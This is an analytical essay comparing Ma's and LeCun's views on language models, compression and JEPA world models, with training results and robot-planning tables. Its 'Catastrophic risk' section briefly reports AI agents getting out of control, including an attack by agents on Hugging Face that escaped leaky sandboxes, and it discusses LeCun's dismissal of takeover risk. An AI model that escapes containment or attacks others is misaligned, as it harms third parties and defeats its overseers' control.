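At each step the model receives a picture of the situation and a text that lists the permitted actions. It writes out its reasoning and then names an action. A program carries out the action and returns any reward, and training makes the outputs that earned rewards more likely. One difficulty is that the reasoning is much longer than the action, so its probability swamps that of the action. Zhai and colleagues reduced its weight:

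log p = λ · log p(reasoning) + log p(action, given the reasoning)

They used values of λ between 0.2 and 0.5. On a simple number task, training failed when λ was 0.7 or more, or 0.1 or less.

| Model | Success on card and number tasks | Success on simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.4% | 17.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| After the same training without written reasoning | 24.3% | 16.3% |
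| GPT-4V | 25.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini | 28.6% | 13.5% |

Most of the gain on the card and number tasks depended on the model writing out its reasoning. The gain on household tasks was small, and on the hardest card task, making 24 from four cards, the trained model succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The trained model's scores are the peaks of its training curves, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

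This joint paper makes it harder to describe Ma and LeCun simply as sceptics, because it provides some of the evidence that language models can learn to act. It combines generative models with reinforcement learning and reports that the combination works. In February 2025, nine months after it appeared, LeCun told a conference near Paris that researchers should abandon both, according to *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, an account by the French business school HEC. His advice doesn't strictly contradict the paper, because a method can be useful without leading to human-level intelligence, and one of eleven authors need not share every hope behind a project.

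### LeCun: thin data, compounding errors and unpredictable detail

LeCun's public case against LLMs begins by comparing the data a child sees with the text used to train an LLM. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second, so in that time the two eyes deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large LLM, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

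The calculation counts raw signal, much of which is redundant. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and LeCun's own architecture discards most visual detail as useless. The byte count therefore doesn't measure how much a child learns. The conclusion also concerns only text, whereas current leading models take images as well.

His second argument is that errors compound. At the Paris conference he warned that an LLM's predictions can lead to "exponential divergence", because each new token (a word or part of a word) builds on the ones before it. If the chance of an error is e at every token, the chance of none in n tokens is

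(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If it catches nine errors out of ten, the rate of lasting errors falls by a factor of ten, which moves the result down one row in this table:

| Lasting errors per token | No lasting error in 1,000 tokens | No lasting error in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
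| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |

So the argument depends on how well models notice and repair their mistakes, and the formula can't settle that. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai, Tong, Ma and others, without LeCun, let a model revise its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. More rounds of checking led to better results on unfamiliar versions of a task. An error in a long text also doesn't have to ruin it, since many different wordings can be correct.

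LeCun's third argument, from his 2022 paper, is that video is too unpredictable for a model to predict pixel by pixel. He told Gamble that he had spent about ten years trying and failing to make models do this. This is a good reason not to treat video like text, but a weaker objection to multimodal models, which can take in an image without having to predict one.

The argument LeCun now presses hardest is that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions. He told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable of doing this". At Brown University in April 2026 he was slightly more cautious, saying that almost none of today's agents can do it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He regards reasoning as a search through imagined outcomes, and written reasoning as a very inefficient substitute. The experiment by Zhai and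 colleagues shows that written reasoning can help a great deal, but it does not show whether their model foresaw the results of its actions.

LeCun has a commercial stake in this dispute, as do the companies he criticizes. AMI Labs, which builds world models, had raised more than $1 billion by the time of the Brown lecture. He said there that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". He predicted that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path.

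### Ma: compressing what people have already compressed

Ma objects more to how LLMs learn than to the kind of data they learn from. In *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence*, a December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he argues that language is already the result of compression. People and their ancestors learned about the world through their senses, and language encodes a small part of what they learned. An LLM treats text as raw data and compresses it again by finding its statistical structure. Ma thinks this process may only memorize and regenerate the text, and that people mistake the result for understanding.

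He uses "memorizing" to cover both storing exact copies and learning the distribution of the data well enough to produce new examples from it. He distinguishes four stages in which life has gathered knowledge: evolution, learning by individual brains, shared culture, and science. The first three mostly accumulate experience. Science also needs abstraction, the step from what people have observed to what they could never observe. For example, someone who has counted to 500 realizes that the numbers never end, and geometers assume that parallel lines never meet.

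Ma thinks LLMs have not taken that step, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He asks whether compression and abstraction differ, and compares the question with Turing's attempt to define what is computable. He calls for either a proof that they are the same or a way to measure the difference. He believes machines can eventually acquire the ability to abstract, though nobody yet knows the mechanism. His doubts extend beyond LLMs, and by his standard, replacing text with video would not be enough to produce abstraction. He says the past decade of AI has mostly reproduced the formation of empirical memory, and that his own book deals mainly with that level too.

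He also objects to the idea that accumulating knowledge can lead to general intelligence. He argues that any body of knowledge will fail somewhere in a new situation, and that only the ability to revise it is general. This argument is stronger against a model with fixed knowledge than against one that can learn from feedback.

Chu and colleagues tested a narrower form of the distinction between memorizing and understanding. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it earns a reward for success, on two tasks whose rules changed after training. The first task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The models learned with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then had to count them as 11, 12 and 13. The second was to navigate city streets, first with compass directions and then with "left" and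 "right". The table gives the results under the new rules when the model received the tasks as text.

| Task under the new rule | Before either training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Models trained by imitation learned the old rule so thoroughly that they did worse than before, while those trained by reinforcement learning learned something that carried over. The effect on the card task was small, and reinforcement learning still needed some supervised training first to stabilize the format of the answers. Even so, the paper, which Ma co-authored, shows that a language model can do more than repeat its training examples. In the interview, ten months after the paper, Ma says he doesn't know whether a model trained this way understands logic or only imitates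 people who do.

In the interview, he also cites *Eyes Wide Shut?* as evidence that multimodal models understand little about space. The paper tested GPT-4V in November 2023, so its results were two years old by the time of the interview.

### The record of 2026

The strongest challenge to both arguments comes from mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also cite a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

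Work of that length is hard to reconcile with a simple form of the compounding argument. If a model made one lasting error per 1,000 tokens, it would complete a 10,000-token task without one only about once in 22,000 attempts. The models must either make far fewer errors or correct most of them.

LeCun replies that mathematics and code are the cases that favour LLMs. He told Gamble that LLMs work so well in these fields because manipulating symbols is itself the basis of reasoning there. He repeated the exception in Seoul on 12 October 2026. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports him as saying that current AI replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

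The reply is consistent with his view in 2022 that words are easier to predict than video. But it doesn't resolve the problem with the compounding argument, because a proof is made of tokens like any other text and one false step can ruin it. A better explanation may be that proof checkers and software tests catch mistakes easily. If so, the important distinction is whether a task can be checked reliably, and some physical tasks, such as fitting a part into a machine, are easy to check.

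LeCun also told Gamble that LLMs will never handle everyday matters that need a little common sense and planning. The best models' scores on Humanity's First Exam are evidence against the claim about common sense. They provide little evidence about planning, since the benchmark's prompts require single answers and only 24 of the 544 concern physical common sense or cause and effect. Success in mathematics does little to refute his claims about robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

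The proofs raise a different difficulty for Ma. He named the creation of new theorems as an ability whose mechanism science does not yet understand, and AI systems now help to produce them. He could answer that a correct proof doesn't show how a system found it, and that imitating human reasoning might be enough to find one. But without the measurable definition of abstraction that he asks for, nobody can tell from a proof whether the system used abstraction. His description of LLMs as mainly memorizing has become less plausible, at least if it implies that they can't produce new knowledge.

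### Catastrophic risk

Ma does not discuss catastrophic risk in the December 2025 interview. LeCun dismisses it often and bluntly. Forlini interviewed him for Fortune in October 2026 (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun said he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

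Forlini also asked about recent incidents of AI agents getting out of control, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. LeCun blamed people, saying that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". 박 reports that in Seoul LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, saying that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress will be gradual. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

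LeCun does see risks in today's agents. At Brown he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. This is compatible with his view of extinction, since a system can cause an accident without being able to take over the world. But his reassurance about extinction depends partly on current AI being limited, and the results of 2026 have called his judgement of LLMs into question. That argument also doesn't apply to the more capable systems he hopes to build. For those he relies on design. At the Paris conference he called for systems that are controllable and "safe by design", and his 2022 architecture lets designers fix a machine's basic drives, though the paper did not test this safeguard.

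## 2025 to 2026: where closed-loop compression and JEPA agree and differ

In 2025 both groups published simpler ways to prevent collapse. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Ma's group, builds on DINO and DINOv2, then the leading methods for learning from images without labels. DINO uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student receives one crop of an image, the teacher receives a larger crop, and training pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

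Both networks could still collapse, so DINO adds safeguards. An extra layer expands the features to 65,536 numbers, another step subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, and other settings change on a schedule during training. When Wu and colleagues changed the teacher's averaging rate or the schedule, or removed a normalization step, training broke down early.

### One term against collapse

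Their replacement, SimDINO, keeps the teacher but removes most of the safeguards. It minimizes

½ · average ‖z_s − z_t‖² − γ · R

Here z_s and z_t are the student's and the teacher's features for two crops of one picture. R is the coding rate of the student's features, and γ sets its weight. Apart from the teacher, this objective is nearly the same as that of EMP-SSL, the last of the joint papers on learning from images. The table shows how often a linear probe chose the right ImageNet class after 100 epochs of training, with a medium-sized and a large vision transformer.

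| Method | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.3% | training failed |
| SimDINO | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| DINOv2 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| SimDINOv2 | 79.7% | 82.4% |

DINO failed on the large network with settings copied from the medium one, so it might have worked with careful tuning. On the medium network, SimDINO's lead over DINO shrank from 1.0 to 0.6 points when both methods trained for twice as long. SimDINO's main advantage is therefore that it is easier to train, and its accuracy gains are mostly small.

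Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, can do without the teacher too. They compare existing safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole, and ask instead what distribution the features ought to have. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. They minimize

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · SIGReg

The prediction error is the squared distance between the features of each crop and the average over the picture's large crops. SIGReg measures how far the features are from the Gaussian. It picks about a thousand random directions at a time, uses the Epps–Pulley statistical test to compare the features' positions along each direction with a bell curve, and averages the results. Because each training step draws new directions, a departure from the Gaussian is unlikely to go undetected for long.

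LeJEPA reached 79% on the ImageNet probe with a very large vision transformer. SimDINOv2 reached 82.4% with a smaller network, but the two papers used different set-ups. About 50 networks of eight types trained with LeJEPA scored between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its training loss tracked accuracy closely, so researchers can compare models without labels.

SimDINO can also run without a teacher. With a small network, removing the teacher lowered its probe accuracy from 73.6% to 68.0%, while DINO collapsed.

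Both papers replace a collection of tricks with one explicit term that controls how the features spread out. Both methods are also related to VICReg. Wu and colleagues describe VICReg as similar in spirit to SimDINO, with a different penalty on covariance. Balestriero and LeCun show that their method becomes VICReg if its test checks only the mean and standard deviation along each direction. For still images they recommend leaving out the predictor, which makes this version of LeJEPA closer to VICReg than to the JEPA of 2022, which infers what is missing.

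### Two lines or a round cloud

The two terms differ in which feature distributions satisfy them. Suppose a network's features are split equally among four points, (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). Their mean is zero, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. When the mean is zero, the coding rate depends only on the variances and covariances. With ε² = 0.5 it is ½ log(5 × 5) = 1.609, the same as for a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero for both distributions.

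LeJEPA's test can distinguish them. Projected onto the diagonal, every feature falls at either 1 or −1, whereas most features from a Gaussian would fall near 0. For 1,000 features, the test's score in this direction is about 109, while Gaussian features would score about 1 on average.

Yet the four points also satisfy Ma's principle of parsimony, since they lie on two perpendicular lines. With each line treated as a group, the rate reduction is 0.511, compared with only 0.150 for a Gaussian cloud split into two groups by which axis each point is nearer. Balestriero and LeCun tested a closely related shape, an X made of two crossing lines, hidden in a 512-dimensional space. They call it degenerate, and in their experiment SIGReg unfolded it into a round cloud.

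Their case for the Gaussian assumes that the features' later use is unknown. With a linear probe, unequal spread makes the result depend more on which training examples are available, and for some tasks it also increases a systematic error. This argument supports equal spread, which the four points already have. It is also a worst-case argument, since unequal spread can help when the labels depend mainly on the directions with the most spread. The preference for a Gaussian specifically comes from a second proof, about classifiers that label an input based on its neighbours. Among distributions with the same overall variance, the Gaussian gives these classifiers the smallest average squared bias.

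Ma assumes that the world contains distinct kinds of things, each with its own few ways of varying. If that is right, separate subspaces keep cats and cars apart, while a Gaussian distribution leaves no gaps between them. The separation may not help if the later task ignores those kinds. Neither side has shown that its way of arranging representations is best for everything a machine might have to learn.

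In practice the conflict is milder. Like EMP-SSL, SimDINO does nothing to enforce the subspaces Ma wants. It permits them, and LeJEPA penalizes them.

### What the decoder is for

In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Ma and his co-authors argue that a system needs both encoding and decoding to make sure its representation is correct and consistent. LeCun rejects training a model to predict pixels. The closed loop of 2022 does not conflict with his view, because it compares only features. If the encoder does not record where each leaf on a tree is, the decoder can put the leaves anywhere without penalty.

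The two approaches still differ in which details the encoder learns to discard. Ma's encoder is trained to make the original and regenerated features differ, which favors keeping details such as misplaced leaves, as far as its limited number of features allows. A JEPA's training favors dropping details that the predictor can't infer, as LeCun intends. Ma's writing is not entirely consistent about comparing features, though. The book's closing chapter, *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, defines the error that should correct a memory as the difference between the data and their estimate, not between two sets of features.

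Balestriero and LeCun concede that reconstruction itself guards against collapse, because a system that has to recover its input can't give every input the same features.

Recent evidence favours predicting features when the goal is to act. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a study of what video models' features contain. It credits prediction, rather than reconstruction, with making those features relevant to actions. In the experiments in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), predicting features was also more robust than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable or planning was hard. These results are good support for LeCun's objection to predicting pixels, but much weaker evidence against Ma's loop, which also measures its errors in features.

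### Planning with a JEPA

LeCun's 2022 paper reported no planning experiment, but *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-authored, did. The team trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder received clips with patches missing, and a predictor estimated the features of those patches. To prevent collapse, the team used a slowly changing teacher, the kind of safeguard that LeJEPA made optional five months later.

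They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's position in every frame, so the predictor could learn how a given movement changes the features of the next frame. They had no rewards, and some showed failed attempts. To choose a movement, the system

1. encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal;
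2. draws possible movements at random and predicts the features that each would lead to;
3. keeps those whose predicted features are closest to the goal's, draws new ones around them and repeats;
4. carries out the resulting movement, looks again and replans.

LeCun had proposed using gradients to improve a plan, and Assran and colleagues mention this as a possible later improvement. They tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

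| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These rates are rough because each task had only 20 trials, but the advantage over Octo is large on most tasks that involve an object. Rates are harder to compare across tasks. For example, the robot picked up and placed the box more often than it succeeded in the separate grasping test.

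Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many movements in each round. This supports LeCun's claim that generating detailed video is a wasteful way to plan, although the two models differ in much more than what they predict.

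The demonstration leaves much of the 2022 design untested. For picking and placing, people supplied three goal pictures and set how many steps the robot should spend on each. In the 2022 design, the configurator was supposed to divide tasks into subgoals, but LeCun had left that module unsolved. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. They report that prediction errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, which is the weakness LeCun attributes to LLMs. The robot limits this accumulation by observing the scene again after every movement, much as a language model can reduce its errors by checking its work.

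Newer systems improve on these results. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a system that organizes its predictions around objects succeeded in 86.1% of attempts at a set of robot-arm tasks. V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the 2025 model, succeeded in 35.2%, and replacing only its predictor raised that to 58.3%. On tasks that required placing an object, Slot-JEPA succeeded 76.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2.1 never did. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports experiments on real robots with goals given as pictures. Small models tended to depend on a single attempt at grasping, while larger ones could recover from a bad approach. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the whole JEPA from pixels rather than starting with a frozen encoder.

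Cui and colleagues derive a bound that links a JEPA's training error to its planning regret, or how much worse its plans are than the best available ones. The bound also contains a trade-off over the number of features, which Ma's group had already recognized in 2022.

Ma's programme has fewer results on action. The applications in the book include images, three-dimensional objects, human body motion and text. Ma and LeCun's joint reinforcement-learning paper did train a model to act, but the model was a language model with an image encoder, not a closed loop.

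Ma's framework also reveals a limit of V-JEPA 2. The robot observes the result of each movement and corrects its plan, but its encoder and predictor do not change after training. In *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, Ma and his co-authors say the key to emulating an animal brain is to move from such fixed models to systems that keep learning from their own errors. They propose a "Wiener test", named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, to determine whether a system can correct itself and create new knowledge without outside supervision. V-JEPA 2, as Assran and colleagues used it, would not pass. But Ma and his co-authors present a fully autonomous closed-loop memory as the "immediate next step", so it is a goal for their own programme too.

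### Where the layers come from

Ma wants to derive the network itself from the objective. His group's best-known attempt after ReduNet is CRATE, a transformer introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), which Tong co-wrote. Its objective combines rate reduction with a preference for sparse features. Each layer performs one round of improvement on this objective, using an operation similar to attention to compress the features towards a set of subspaces and a second operation to make them sparser.

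This lets researchers check whether a layer works as intended. In a longer paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), Ma's group measured the objective at each layer and found the internal features easier to interpret than those of ordinary transformers. The group reports strong results on ImageNet but says it did not try to compete with heavily engineered transformers. CRATE therefore provides stronger evidence that a derived network can work than that deriving a network improves its accuracy.

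LeCun and his collaborators are largely indifferent to network architecture. Balestriero and LeCun write that the details of the network are "irrelevant to our study", and they test LeJEPA on standard designs to show this. SimDINO also uses ordinary vision transformers, so Ma's objective does not depend on his architecture.

The longer-term plans differ more. Ma and his co-authors regard backpropagation, the usual way of training every layer of a network from one overall error, as brute force that would take too many resources in nature. They propose, as an explicit conjecture, many small closed loops arranged in a hierarchy, like the columns of the brain's cortex, each learning mostly from local errors. LeCun's 2022 design also has a hierarchy, with more abstract higher levels, but it relies on gradients passing through all its modules.

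### Two meanings of "world model"

In the preface to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Ma and his co-authors describe a learned representation as a memory of the external world, which they say people now informally call a "world model". Such a memory can fill in or predict missing information from what an agent observes. LeCun's world model has the narrower task of predicting what will happen if the agent takes a particular action. His broader aim includes memory too, since Fortune (2025) reports that his company wants to build systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions.

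The two meanings could fit together, since an action can be one of the things a prediction depends on. But a memory of observations is not enough, because, as the closing chapter of Ma's book points out, nobody can learn causal relationships from the distribution of data alone. Someone who has only watched umbrellas and rain could predict each from the other without knowing that opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. The same limit applies to V-JEPA 2's million hours of internet video. The 62 hours of robot recordings matter so much because they show which movement came before each change.

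These contrasts come mostly from comparing separate writings by Ma, LeCun and their groups, not from a published debate. The closing chapter of Ma's book mentions neither LeCun nor JEPA. The book first appeared in August 2025 as *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*. The second version, dated March 2026, has the new title and adds a theoretical account of DINO and related methods. Tong contributed to it.

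LeCun is pursuing his version through AMI Labs in Paris, where he is executive chairman. Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology company Nabla, is chief executive. In December 2025 the company was seeking €500 million (about $586 million). By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. V-JEPA 2 and LeJEPA came out while LeCun was still at Meta, so they are not AMI Labs products, though their results support the idea behind the company.
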